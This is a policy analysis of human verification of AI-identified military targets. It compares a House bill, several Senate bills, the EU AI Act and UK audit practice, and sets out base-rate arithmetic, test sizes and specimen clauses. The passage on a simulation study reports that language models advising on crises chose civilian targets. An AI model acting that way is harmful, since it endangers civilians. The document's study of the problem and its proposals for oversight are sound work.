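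The bill's "secondary" source must be additional to the first but need not be independent of it. In the case of the Minab strike, people had written the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated entry on the school. An officer who compared Maven's recommendation with that entry would have consulted data that AI had not generated, and could have recorded the target as verified. The reviewers in the Belgrade embassy case would also have met the requirement, because an analyst had typed the wrong location into the database by hand. The clause protects against targets that AI has invented, but in both cases people had supplied the wrong information, and checking it against other human records of the same origin would not have exposed the mistake.

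The most demanding word is "verifies". The male-voice check that officers described in Gaza used a source that AI had not generated, so only this word could rule it out. Whether it would is unclear, because the bill doesn't specify what the commander must verify about the target or how sure the commander must be. American forces also have a customary duty to verify that a target is a military objective, and lawyers would probably read that duty into the clause, but it would be simpler to write it in.

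### Which systems, and at what moment?

The bill defines "artificial intelligence" and "autonomous weapon system" but not "artificial intelligence-enabled system". On a broad reading, the term covers targeting software such as Maven, which Directive 3000.09 and the UN text leave out. It might also cover a bomber whose crew used AI to plan the refueling stops. But the duty to verify applies to a target "of such system". The Pentagon could argue that Maven has no targets of its own, because commanders choose them, and so falls outside the clause. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence stating that the term includes software that identifies, ranks or recommends targets.

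Human verification is hard to time for autonomous weapons. Before activation, there may be only a category of target, such as "radar vehicles", and an area to search, and after activation the weapon may strike before anyone sees the specific target.

The secretary of defense, who writes the procedures, could resolve this in two ways. The first is to require a person to confirm each target after the weapon has found it. The weapon would then no longer operate autonomously, so the clause would amount to a five-year ban on autonomous attacks, except by the missile-defense systems that the bill exempts. The sponsors probably did not intend that, since elsewhere they accept "oversight" as an alternative to approval. The second is to let the operator verify the category and area beforehand, for example by checking recent satellite images for enemy radars. This is feasible but a much weaker check,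 because it would not detect a weapon that mistakes a weather station for a radar an hour later.

### What Congress would find out

H.R. 9729 does not require anyone to record the verification. The Pentagon could name the responsible commander but have no evidence of which source that person consulted. An inspector might then have to rely on the commander's memory.

The bill requires only one report to Congress, due within a year of enactment. The report must describe the verification procedures and the extent to which they have "prevented or delayed" the use of force. Suppose that in that year commanders consider 5,000 targets identified with AI. Verification delays 400 strikes and stops 50, and later intelligence shows that 35 of the 50 targets were civilian. The report would have to cover the delayed and cancelled strikes, but it could leave out the 35 mistakes. If it did, then when the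 clause expired after five years, opponents of renewing it would have official figures on the strikes it delayed or stopped, but supporters would have none on the mistakes it prevented.

### The missile-defense exemption

None of these duties would apply to American missile defense systems, or to other defensive systems that engage missiles, munitions or other weapons used against the United States or its forces, because a crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile has no time to look for another source.

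The exemption is broader than this reason justifies. The bill waives the duty to name the responsible commander, even though the unit can do this when the shift begins and lose no time during an attack. It also exempts any "missile defense system", whatever the system fires at. The Patriot system that shot down a British aircraft in 2003, killing two airmen, would have been exempt.

The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act), which Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced on June 8, is more careful on this point. It exempts systems used exclusively against incoming munitions only if there is too little time for a person to authorize each engagement and death or serious injury to any person is not a reasonably foreseeable consequence. A battery commander whose radar covers a busy return route for friendly aircraft would have trouble meeting the second condition,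 particularly since Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

### Which records the Senate bills require

The HALO Act requires each covered weapon to produce and keep "records of target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" in enough detail for someone to review compliance after an engagement. The other main Senate proposals have similar clauses, but they differ in which systems they cover and how firmly they require the records.

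Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which lists the same three kinds of record, in the U.S. Senate on June 4. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York had introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* there two days earlier. The Senate Armed Services Committee then put its own version into the annual defense bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee largely followed a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and added substantial parts of Kelly's.

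| Proposal | Systems covered by the records clause | What the records must contain | How firm the duty is |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALO Act (Schiff) | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to propose, rank or engage targets, but not systems that only identify them | Target selection data, decision logic, operator actions | No exception for practicability |
| Kelly's bill | Autonomous weapons and any other AI capability of the department | The same three | "To the maximum extent practicable" |
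| Gillibrand's bill | High-consequence AI, including software that recommends targets | No list; enough for oversight, investigation and after-action review | "As appropriate to the application" |
| Committee's defense bill | Autonomous weapons and military AI | Target selection data and logic, in the Arms Control Association's summary | Not public in the summaries |
| H.R. 9729 | None | None | None |

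The HALO Act has the firmest wording, but it does not apply to systems that are not weapons, or to a system whose "sole purpose and outcome" is to identify potential targets. Target recognition software that passes its labels to a planner could fall outside the Act for either reason. The weapon's log would then record the target the planner entered, but not the score, image or software version behind it. An auditor of Lavender or Maven would most need those missing details.

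Kelly's bill would cover such software, since it applies to any AI capability that the department operates. Its weakness is the word "practicable", which raises the same problem as "feasible" in Article 57. A unit that kept no log during a fast campaign could argue that keeping one was impracticable. Gillibrand's bill also covers software that recommends targets. It would bar the department from deploying such software until an official at least as senior as an under secretary had confirmed in writing that logging was in place. An inspector could ask for that document, but it would not show what the log contains. A clause combining Gillibrand's coverage with Schiff's list and firmness would be better than any of the bills.

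"Decision logic" also needs a definition. If it means the software's score, the threshold and the version in use, a computer can save it automatically. If it means the reason a neural network called a particular vehicle a tank, nobody may be able to supply it, and many systems could not meet the duty.

"Operator actions" could likewise mean no more than a click. But the HALO Act also requires operators to analyze the software's output, and the records must be detailed enough to show compliance. An inspector could reasonably argue that the log must therefore include the images the operator opened and the time spent on them, not just clicks. This argument is possible only because the bill states what the operator must do as well as what the system must record.

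Kelly's bill would also fill the gap in the House report to Congress by setting up a central repository of incidents, modeled on the way airlines and pilots report safety problems. Units would have to report cases in which AI selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired, so a false label that an operator caught would count. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's defense bill contains a repository that also covers near misses. If units report honestly, Congress could find out how many errors human review catches.

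### Objects and people in Gillibrand's bill

Gillibrand's bill would ban autonomous weapons with a few exceptions, some of which depend on a distinction between people and "materiel targets". A materiel target is a weapon, munition, military vehicle, vessel or aircraft, an unmanned system, or another military object, but never an individual. One exception would allow an operator-supervised autonomous weapon to defend a base or a crewed ship against a sudden or massed attack, as long as it selects only materiel targets.

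An auditor can check much of this from the weapon's list of target types, as with the limit that disappeared from the UN text. But the term "military vehicle" applies regardless of who is inside, so an autonomous weapon could lawfully select a truck carrying prisoners of war. "Other military object" is loose enough to include a requisitioned bus.

The distinction protects people only from weapons that choose targets by themselves. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack what an operator has selected, may still be used against individuals. An operator who accepts a software label on a man and presses a button has selected him. The bill partly makes up for this with general duties. An accountable person must have access, to the extent technically feasible, to the information needed to understand significant recommendations, and must have the practical ability to override them. But the bill does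 not require that person to consult anything beyond the recommendation.

The secretary could ask Congress for permission to field a prohibited weapon, which would require a joint resolution naming the system and its mission. The permission would last three years. To renew it, the secretary would have to certify that the system had operated within its approved limits, which would be difficult without reliable records.

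### Where the bills stand

The U.S. House of Representatives referred H.R. 9729 to its Committee on Armed Services. Any of these bills that has not become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, so their best chance is to be included in the defense bill that Congress passes every year.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version in June by 18 votes to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The committee says in its summary that the provisions put the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons and AI into law, with standards for human judgment and testing. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, credit Sen. Kelly with adding the provision on human authority over lethal force.

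The committee gave much of the testing to the Pentagon's independent test office. The Arms Control Association points out that the administration's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If the cut left the office unable to run the tests, the duty to certify weapons would be a weaker safeguard.

MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the bill then stalled in the Senate, where a vote to begin debate failed by 50 to 46 on July 14. Democrats objected to the president's military actions involving Iran and to the level of spending. The House passed its own version by 219 to 206 on July 22. That version includes a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department.

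House and Senate leaders had nearly finished a combined text by December 3 and expected to release it within days, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Her report is about AI chip exports, and on December 5 it was still unknown whether the negotiators had kept the Senate's clauses on autonomous weapons.

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) lists three duties the Pentagon already has to report to Congress. It must notify the defense committees within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09, brief them within 30 days when it changes the directive, and report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. If the revision that the White House ordered in June is complete, the committees should therefore hear of it even if the public does not. None of the three duties requires the Pentagon to report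 how anyone checked a particular target.

### Two people for one face

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces from a street camera with a database of wanted people. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

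Article 12(3) of the EU AI Act requires that the system be able to log when each use began and ended, which reference database it searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. The organization using the system must keep the logs for at least six months. An auditor investigating a wrongful arrest could use the log to retrieve the camera image, identify the database and interview the two people named as verifiers. Omissions are easy to spot because the EU lists individual items, whereas the American bills require broad kinds of records.

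The rule has wide exceptions. It does not apply to software that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, such as a passport gate. It also does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the two-person check as disproportionate. Authorities in these areas are the most likely to use the software and have the power to detain people, so a government can remove the safeguard where a mistake is most serious.

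The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. One reason given in its preamble is that international law is the better framework for regulating lethal force. A European police force without an exemption will need two people to confirm a facial recognition match before stopping a suspect, while the duty to verify a target in war does not specify how many people must do it. If an army lends its software to the police, the Act applies to the police's use of it.

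The duties for these systems were due to take effect on August 2, 2026. The EU has since postponed them to December 2, 2027, so there is no record yet of how auditors apply them.

| Audit question | H.R. 9729 | EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks? | One commander or operator | At least two competent, trained and authorized people |
| What do they check? | "Any target", in an unstated respect | That the person is the one the software named |
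| Against what information? | A secondary source, or data that AI did not wholly generate | Not stated |
| To what certainty? | Not stated | Both must confirm the identification, with no level |
| What record proves it? | None, apart from procedures that name the responsible person | Logged times, database, matching input and names |

Article 14(5) comes closest to requiring independence with the word "separately," which the Act does not define. According to the preamble, the two people may belong to the same organization, one may be the system's operator, and an automatic log entry for each verification can be enough. Two colleagues could therefore comply by taking turns looking at the same pair of photographs, with the software's answer displayed above the images.

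### How a British auditor would test the review

British data protection law treats a decision as automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and gives people additional rights over significant automated decisions. A bank that refuses loans by computer therefore has a reason to show that an employee really reviewed each refusal. The Information Commissioner's Office, the country's data protection regulator, publishes an AI audit toolkit that covers human review.

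Under the regulator's approach, reviewers need the knowledge to understand the software's output, and the authority and independence to overrule it. The organization should also track how often reviewers accept or reject the output, and why. According to the regulator's guidance on AI, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the software and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output.

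A targeting rule could adopt the same presumption, which would remove the ambiguity of a low override rate by requiring the organization to produce evidence of the assessment. A headquarters that approved 99% of software labels would have to show notes, opened images or consulted sources for a sample of them. If it could not, an inspector would treat the strikes as machine decisions. The Claims Commission reasoned similarly about Mekele when it held the missing evidence against Eritrea.

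A person refused a loan can complain, which brings the file to someone's attention, and the bank can reverse the decision. But the victims of a mistaken strike may be dead, and their relatives usually cannot request the file. A military auditor would therefore have to sample files without waiting for complaints.

### Counting people or counting sources

An American fingerprint case shows how a rule that requires a set number of verifiers can fail. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, the FBI ran a computer search for a fingerprint found on a bag of detonators, and the list of candidates included Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. One FBI examiner declared a match, two others confirmed it, and an expert appointed by the court later agreed. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before the Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man. The Justice Department's inspector general found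 that the FBI's verification was compromised because the verifier knew that a colleague had already made the identification.

Four trained people had confirmed the match, twice the number the EU requires, but they had all examined the same blurred print, which did resemble Mayfield's. The FBI had found no record that he had recently traveled abroad, and that information was independent of the print. A rule requiring a second source could have forced someone to weigh it, but only if that source had to be independent of the first. H.R. 9729 would have accepted the fingerprint, since AI had not generated it.

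Requiring a second person catches one person's slip, such as misreading a coordinate or confusing two similar names, while requiring a separate source catches errors in the data that every reader would otherwise repeat. At Minab, a recent satellite image would have helped more than a second officer reading the same database entry. Errors in this field seem to come more often from faulty data than from one person's slip, so if an army can adopt only one safeguard, the separate source is the better choice.

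A second checker also doubles the time spent on every target. Finding another source takes time too, but one new satellite image may cover a dozen targets, so some of that work is shared.

A clause defining independence by source could read: "Before an attack on a target that software has identified, a named person must compare the identification with information that the software did not use and that does not derive from what it used. That person must record the source, its date and the fact it confirms." An auditor could test every part of this. Listening for a male voice, as in Gaza, would fail because the officer would have to record that it confirmed only the suspect's sex. The old database entry would fail if Maven had used it, and its date would be recorded either way. The review in Belgrade would have failed because the reviewers' database contained the same information as the target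 sheet.

The wording would cause trouble for a patrol with one camera. It would need an exception for when no other source was available in time, and units using the exception would have to record why. Commanders might overuse it, but an inspector could count how often each unit relied on it and compare units in similar conditions. Tracing where information comes from is also hard when intelligence agencies protect their sources. An analyst may receive two reports without being told that both come from the same informant. Someone with access to both files would have to certify that the sources are separate, and an outside auditor might have to trust that certificate.

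### Is the check only a ritual?

In a Small Wars Journal article on human judgment, Wesley and Poynton doubt that laws of this kind make anyone safer. They see a rushed click on an approval button as a ritual meant to make it look as if a person decided. They cite the 80% that a tank gunner needed on vehicle flash cards and the 98.8% that experimental software scored. If the software is that much better, a law that makes the gunner the final check could lower accuracy while falsely reassuring the public.

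The criticism of the click is fair in the case of H.R. 9729, which sets no minimum time, training or test for the person who verifies. The remedy is to specify what the click must be based on, and other bills begin to do this. Under the HALO Act, testers "may" examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject the software's suggestions. Changing "may" to "shall" would make this examination mandatory and give auditors a result to read. Kelly's bill would have the Pentagon regularly assess how well operators identify targets without the software, which would replace the flash-card pass mark with current figures for those operators.

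The comparison of 80% with 98.8% is weaker than it looks. The software's score may not hold in new terrain, and a less accurate gunner who judges independently can still catch most of its errors. Both figures also measure only how well the type of vehicle is identified, not how well the gunner or the software can tell whether a truck is carrying soldiers or refugees.

Wesley and Poynton's argument is strongest in missile defense, where a crew has seconds to act and sees only what the computer displays. People are more useful there before the shooting starts. In 2003, that would have meant loading the second friend-or-foe code and connecting the Patriot battery to the wider picture of the airspace. H.R. 9729 exempts missile defense from every duty it creates. Its sponsors could instead waive only the check of each target and require a commander to sign for those preparations before switching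 the system on.

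## Splitting verification into steps that can be measured

H.R. 9729 would require a second source for each target, but the bill doesn't show how many mistakes that source would catch. Measuring this requires dividing verification into steps and counting the errors at each one. Two legal scholars have recently tried to divide it this way. Simple arithmetic on the error counts shows that a human check can help a great deal or hardly at all.

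### Wolf: classifying a target and finding it

Wolf, who writes about decision support software, begins with legal qualification. In this step, someone decides what kinds of person or object an attacker may strike, for example the enemy's mobile missile launchers. He finds little sign that armed forces want AI for this step. The next step is classification, in which someone decides whether a particular object belongs to one of those kinds. If nobody knows where the target is, someone also has to identify and locate it.

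A soldier in the field usually needs only to classify a person as a member of the opposing force or to identify them as a particular wanted individual. Software that first compiles a list and later searches for the people on it has to do both, so it can make a mistake at either step.

Some errors begin earlier, when people choose the features the software will use to classify. A man carrying ammunition for an armed group may be a target because of what he is doing, and software that detects him carrying it uses the fact that matters in law. Soldiers, however, are targets because they belong to the enemy's forces, and a uniform is only good evidence that they do. Wolf calls such evidence a proxy feature. Where fighters wear no uniform, developers combine many weak proxies. In Wolf's made-up example, a person who shows all ten proxies has a 90% probability of belonging to the group, and one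 who shows eight has a 70% probability.

The commander then has to choose how many features are enough. Suppose that people who show every feature are targets 99% of the time, but only half of the real targets show every feature. Requiring every feature would then miss half of the real targets. Accepting 90% of the features would identify more of them but also mistake more civilians for targets.

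Wolf's first precaution is to measure how often the software is wrong, because nobody can judge the value of any other precaution without that figure. Halving the errors helps far more when 20% of the software's proposals are wrong than when 1% are. He accordingly reads "feasible" to mean that an attacker must take a precaution if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military burden. The treaty contains no such formula, and a commander could exaggerate the burden. But a staff can estimate both the benefit and the burden and write them down before an attack.

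Wolf distinguishes a plausibility test from an added feature. In a plausibility test, the reviewer looks at some of the software's own data and judges whether the answer seems right. An added feature is information the software has not used. Listening for a man's voice before approving a name from Lavender was an added feature, but such a check is adequate only if the feature also removes errors.

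### Sari: the duty follows the actual target

The same question is harder for autonomous weapons, because they find their targets after people release them. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides the duty to verify into four elements. Attackers must gather information, assess its reliability, decide whether the person or object is a lawful target, and confirm that what they are about to hit is what they assessed. Sari calls the last element individuation. It failed in Belgrade, where American planners meant to bomb an arms agency but bombed a different building.

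Article 57 refers to "the objectives to be attacked", which Sari reads as the actual objects, not their category. Knowing that rocket launchers are military doesn't settle whether the shape on the sensor is a launcher or a truck. He finds the same approach in the Yugoslavia tribunal's judgment on the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, where the tribunal looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. People who launch a weapon to search for its own targets therefore can't finish verifying at launch, because there is no particular object to verify yet. The duty continues until the weapon has found one, and the weapon performs part of the verification.

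Sari applies this to two Israeli weapons. The Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area and destroys itself when it attacks. It compares radar signals with a stored library of hostile air-defense radars and dives onto a match, but breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb with automatic target recognition. Normally the pilot picks a type of target and allocates one target to each bomb. Sari instead imagines the weapon searching an area for air-defense vehicles and artillery, ranking what it finds and choosing a target.

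| Element | Harpy | SPICE-250 in Sari's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The weapon listens for radar signals in an area that people have set | The weapon searches the area with its cameras |
| Assessing reliability | It compares each signal with the library, to a certainty that people have set | It compares each vehicle with learned images, to a certainty that people have set |
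| Deciding what is a lawful target | People, before launch | People, before launch |
| Individuation | The weapon, which attacks at once | The weapon, which must track its choice until impact |

The Harpy's task is modest because the signal it detects also defines its target category. The bomb has to identify targets by appearance, which is a proxy in Wolf's sense, and a vehicle can look like artillery without being artillery. Both weapons pose the same problem for an auditor, because much of the evidence about what the weapon detected and why it chose its target is on board and is destroyed with the munition unless transmitted first.

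### Where the two accounts part

Wolf and Sari agree that the duty covers every step up to the attack, and neither puts the whole burden on the person who approves the target. In Wolf's example, a staff carefully establishes that one factory is military, but the crew flies so high that it bombs a similar factory nearby.

Wolf and Sari disagree about how much a person must do. Wolf holds that the human operator remains central for legal and ethical reasons. Sari finds nothing in Article 57 that reserves any of his four elements for people. On his reading, the law requires people to verify a target if they can do so better than the machine and their doing so is feasible. A sufficiently capable machine may do the whole job if human involvement would slow the attack until it lost its military value. Wolf also counts the approval of a class of targets as part of verification, but Sari holds that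 such approval can never complete the duty. For Sari, a file is therefore incomplete if it shows that the category is lawful but contains nothing about the particular object.

Sari disagrees more sharply with the ICRC, which argues that legal judgments belong to people, so users must make them at activation for every strike the weapon might carry out. Sari replies that requiring people to verify each target before it exists would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC does not believe. The ICRC can answer this objection in some settings. For example, a commander who sends a weapon for one hour into waters that hold only enemy warships has in effect verified every target it could select. But this answer fails where launchers and trucks share a road, so Sari is right that something remains to be verified there after launch.

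The rule against excessive civilian harm raises the same difficulty, since nobody can estimate the danger to bystanders without knowing where the target is. Sari sees three solutions. The weapon can send its data back for a person to decide, make the assessment itself, or break off the attack whenever it detects civilians nearby. Most specialists think current systems can't make the assessment themselves. Breaking off limits the weapon's usefulness but is the easiest option to test, because engineers can place dummies on a range and count how often the weapon breaks off.

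### When half the flags are wrong

Whether a person or a weapon confirms the target, how far to trust the software's flag depends on how common real targets are, as with the trucks in the desert and near the market. Suppose an area holds 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. The software flags 95 of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900 vehicles, or 99 of them. Of the 194 vehicles it proposes to attack, only 95, or 49%, are launchers, even though it is right about 99% of ordinary vehicles.

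Wolf uses "false positive rate" for two different quantities. He defines it as the share of non-targets that the software wrongly classifies, which here is 1%, but in his examples he uses it for the share of proposed targets that are wrong, which here is 51%. A rule that capped the false positive rate at 1% without defining the term would allow this software.

A reviewer who then checks the flags against separate data, perhaps a video taken from another direction, might approve 95% of the correct flags and 10% of the wrong ones. About 90 launchers and 10 other vehicles would remain, so 90% of the approved targets would be right. A reviewer who looks at the same image as the software and is fooled by the same things might also approve 95% of the correct flags, but 80% of the wrong ones. That would leave about 90 launchers and 79 other vehicles, so only 53% of the approved targets would be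 right.

| Launchers among 10,000 vehicles | Flags that are right | After review with separate data | After review with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 47% | 10% |
| 100 | 49% | 90% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 99% | 93% |

Norway's military manual, one of the national standards Sari lists, allows an attack when it is more likely than not that the target is lawful. The software's flags narrowly fail that test at 49%, but in the middle row they pass at 53%, even though the reviewer let through 79 of the 99 mistakes. France and Spain ask for "reasonable certainty", which would presumably rule out an attack at 53%, but neither gives a figure. Sari thinks it is wrong to look for one fixed threshold, because the certainty required should vary with the military advantage and the danger of a mistake.

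The same person can perform like either reviewer, depending on which trucks she sees. She may approve 10% of ordinary trucks as launchers but 80% of the 99 trucks that fooled the software, such as flatbeds carrying long pipes, because in that image they would fool nearly anyone. A test with planted errors should therefore use mistakes that the software has made. For the same reason, a second reviewer who sees the same pictures as the first will mostly repeat her ten mistakes. A second reviewer who used a third kind of data, and also approved 95% of launchers and 10% of trucks, would reduce those mistakes to about one but would reject four or five more launchers.

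### How many trials are enough

The 1% in this example has to come from a test. If testers show the software 299 civilian vehicles and it flags none of them, they can say with 95% confidence that it flags fewer than 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 299 correct answers in a row would be 0.99^299, or just under 5%. If the software flags one vehicle, the testers need 473 trials to make the same claim.

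Good software can easily fail a test this short. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 vehicles without an error. Sensible testers therefore plan more trials and allow a few mistakes.

Even a proven false-flag rate of 1% is a weak result when launchers are rare. For 90% of the flags to be right without a reviewer, the software in the example could wrongly flag no more than about one ordinary vehicle in 940. Proving that takes about 2,800 error-free trials. Testing a reviewer takes far fewer. If she rejects 29 of the software's false flags in a row, the testers can say with the same confidence that she approves fewer than 10% of them.

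The trials must also be independent, and 300 video frames of one parked truck amount to little more than one trial. The result holds only for the conditions tested. Liu and colleagues' drone images covered 20 combinations of terrain and viewing angle. Showing a 1% error rate in each combination would take 5,980 trials in total, and testing in snow, in darkness or with a different radar would take more.

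### Legal review before a weapon enters service

Such tests belong most naturally in the legal review of new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. According to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), the reviewer may list corrections that would let the weapon pass a later review, and considers whether it needs legal restrictions, special training or its own rules of engagement. A reviewer of recognition software could approve it for bare soil and sandstone and forbid its use over towns until someone has tested it there. An inspector could later check the log against that limit.

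Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, describes the review as a "dyadic process" that can also help commanders understand how to use a weapon lawfully. If so, the officer who relies on the software should be given its error rates and the conditions under which they were measured. An officer who knew only that the software had "passed" could not work out that half of its flags would be wrong.

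Lavender and Maven are not weapons in the ordinary sense, so a state might never review them. An article in the legal magazine *JUSTICE* argues that tools such as Israel's Gospel invite review as means of warfare because they guide decisions about attacks. It also notes that the United States, unlike Israel, conducts weapon reviews without having joined the Protocol.

Opinio Juris' *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026) calls these reviews essential but insufficient. One reason is that AI is a set of techniques that armed forces apply to many tasks, so approval for one task is weak evidence about the next. Reviewers also have to foresee a system's effects in the normal or expected circumstances of its use, as the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* explains, but AI performance can be unreliable and hard to evaluate. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing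 Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that states are fielding systems before anyone has reliably and independently tested them, and that data from one war may be a poor test for another. It argues that withdrawing a bad system later is not a sufficient safeguard, because people will already have served as test subjects.

An enemy can make this worse by changing how its vehicles look, because the 299 trials are evidence about the next vehicle only if it comes from the same mix as the vehicles tested. Suppose launcher crews begin to hide under the tarpaulins that local farmers use. Developers retrain the software until it again finds 95 of the 100 launchers, but it now also flags 3% of the other vehicles, not the 1% still shown on the certificate from before the war. That is 297 wrong flags, so only 24% of all flags are right.

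Reviewers cannot test for every trick in advance, but they can set conditions under which their approval lapses. One useful signal is the rate of flags, which the unit can measure without knowing which flags are right. The tests led the unit to expect about 194 flags per 10,000 vehicles, and it now gets 392. Either the enemy has far more launchers than intelligence believed or the software is failing, and both possibilities need investigating. Software that keeps learning in service also raises the question of when to review it again. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* approaches this question through states' experience with cyber weapons that change after release.

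Some of these requirements belong in the purchase contract. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) describes procurement as a way for states to put their legal obligations into practice. A ministry that wants test results for each terrain, or a log that stores the score and the software version, will pay less if it asks for them before the supplier builds the system.

### Legal rules as metrics and as code

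Some researchers have tried to build the law into the measurements or into the machine. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) turns legal rules into scores for language models that give military advice. The Civilian Target Rate tracks attacks on civilian objects, and the Dual-use Target Rate tracks those on objects with both civilian and military uses. Two other scores record the average and the highest number of civilian deaths that a model accepts. Three models played 90 simulated crises, and all three chose some civilian targets. The average per simulation ranged from 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 to 3.47 for LLaMA 3.1.

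Newer models have replaced all three, so the scores matter less than the method, which lets a buyer compare systems before choosing one. The method depends on the simulation's designer knowing which objects are civilian. A commander in a war does not know this and needs verification to find out. Drinkall's scores can show that a model will attack a school it has correctly identified, but not that it has mistaken a school for a barracks.

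*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture that ties every AI agent to an identified legal person and checks each action against machine-readable legal terms as it happens. In a military version, the mission plan would supply those terms. The system would refuse any engagement outside the plan and record who had authorized each engagement it allowed. An auditor could establish who was responsible far better than from most current logs. The system would not have helped at Minab, where the school was on the target list and an attack on it would have counted as authorized. The proposal is untested, and the paper lists empirical validation among its open questions.

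Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* recommends safety engineering practices, with layers of protection throughout a system's life. This suits verification because no single layer has to be perfect. Ten wrong approvals out of 99 is a good result for a layer with another behind it, though it would be poor for a final safeguard.

### A specimen requirement for military vehicles

The clauses below combine these ideas for software that proposes vehicles to a human decision-maker. The numbers are illustrative, and an armed force would set its own.

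| | Clause | Checkable, or a matter of judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The software may propose only types of combat vehicle on an approved list. | Checkable from the list loaded into it |
| 2 | Before use, testers must show with 95% confidence that it flags fewer than 1% of civilian vehicles, for each terrain, sensor and range of viewing angles in which the unit will use it. | Checkable from test records; how well the test vehicles resemble local traffic is judgment |
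| 3 | Before each operation, the commander must record how many listed and other vehicles are probably in the area, what share of approved targets should therefore be right, and what share is required. | The entries are checkable; the estimates and the required level are judgment |
| 4 | An analyst must record what the image shows before the software displays its label. | Checkable from the order of the log |
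| 5 | A named person must compare the identification with information that the software did not use and that does not derive from what it used. The information must be less than 30 minutes old. The person must record its source, its time and the fact it confirms. | Checkable, if someone with access to the sources certifies that they are separate |
| 6 | That person must record why the vehicle is a lawful target now, and any sign that it is wrecked, abandoned, serving as an ambulance or carrying prisoners. | The entry is checkable; the reasoning is judgment |
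| 7 | If no separate source is available in time, the commander may waive clause 5 and must record why. | The number of waivers is checkable; each reason is judgment |
| 8 | The unit must keep the image, score, threshold, software version and all entries for ten years. | Checkable |
| 9 | Each month a supervisor must test reviewers on false flags that the software has produced, and withdraw any reviewer who approves more than one in ten. | Checkable |
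| 10 | Approval of the software lapses if it flags twice as many vehicles as the tests predicted, until testers repeat clause 2. | Checkable |

Clause 5 matters most, and it has a precedent. Sari reports that Denmark's military manual already calls for the intelligence behind a target to include several types of information, preferably independent ones. Clause 3 stops a unit from relying on clause 5 where launchers are very rare. With ten launchers among 10,000 vehicles, more than half of the targets approved by even the better reviewer would be wrong, so a commander who had required 90% of approved targets to be correct would need another source or would have to hold fire.

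The list in clause 1 leaves out civilian trucks that an army has requisitioned. People may still find and attack such a truck, but not on the basis of its shape. Clause 6 contains the legal judgment that remains once the vehicle's type is settled. An auditor can compare the stated reason with the saved images and judge it weak, but two honest auditors may disagree.

### What changes for people

For people, four of the clauses need rewriting and the others can stay.

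| | Clause for people | Checkable, or a matter of judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The commander must name the legal ground for attacking this person, such as membership of the enemy's armed forces or direct participation in hostilities, and the role or conduct that supports it. | The entry is checkable; whether the conduct is enough is judgment, and states disagree about the law |
| 2 | Staff must check a random sample of the people whom the software proposes, using information that it did not have, and repeat this after any change to its threshold, features or data. | Checkable that they did so; doubtful cases are judgment |
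| 5 | At least one separate source must report the role or conduct itself, and another must confirm that the person at the location is the person named. Staff must repeat the second check if they lose sight of the person. | The existence and time of the sources are checkable; their reliability is judgment |
| 6 | Someone must observe the person until impact, with the means to stop or divert the attack, and must do so if the person surrenders or is too badly hurt to fight. | The means are checkable in a trial; recognizing surrender or incapacity is judgment |

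The new clause 5 follows from Wolf's distinction between the legally relevant fact and its proxies. Changing phones often is a proxy for belonging to an armed group, but a smuggler or a frightened man may do it too, and ten more proxies of that kind may all mislead in the same way. A witness who saw a man command a rocket crew reports his role directly. The repeated identification comes from Norway's manual, which according to Sari requires it when an attacker loses sight of the person.

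Testing is harder when the targets are people, because no range can supply 299 civilians who behave as civilians do in that war. Legal categories are also a problem, because the ICRC counts civilians as directly participating in hostilities only if their act causes sufficient harm, causes it directly, and is linked to the fighting on behalf of one side. Vestner considers the first two criteria observable, but the third depends heavily on what the person seems to intend. A man with a rifle on a street corner may be covering the enemy's retreat or guarding his own shop. Vestner expects that armed forces using AI will either infer intent from behavior or leave it out, and that a preset level of statistical certainty will replace the reasonable commander test.

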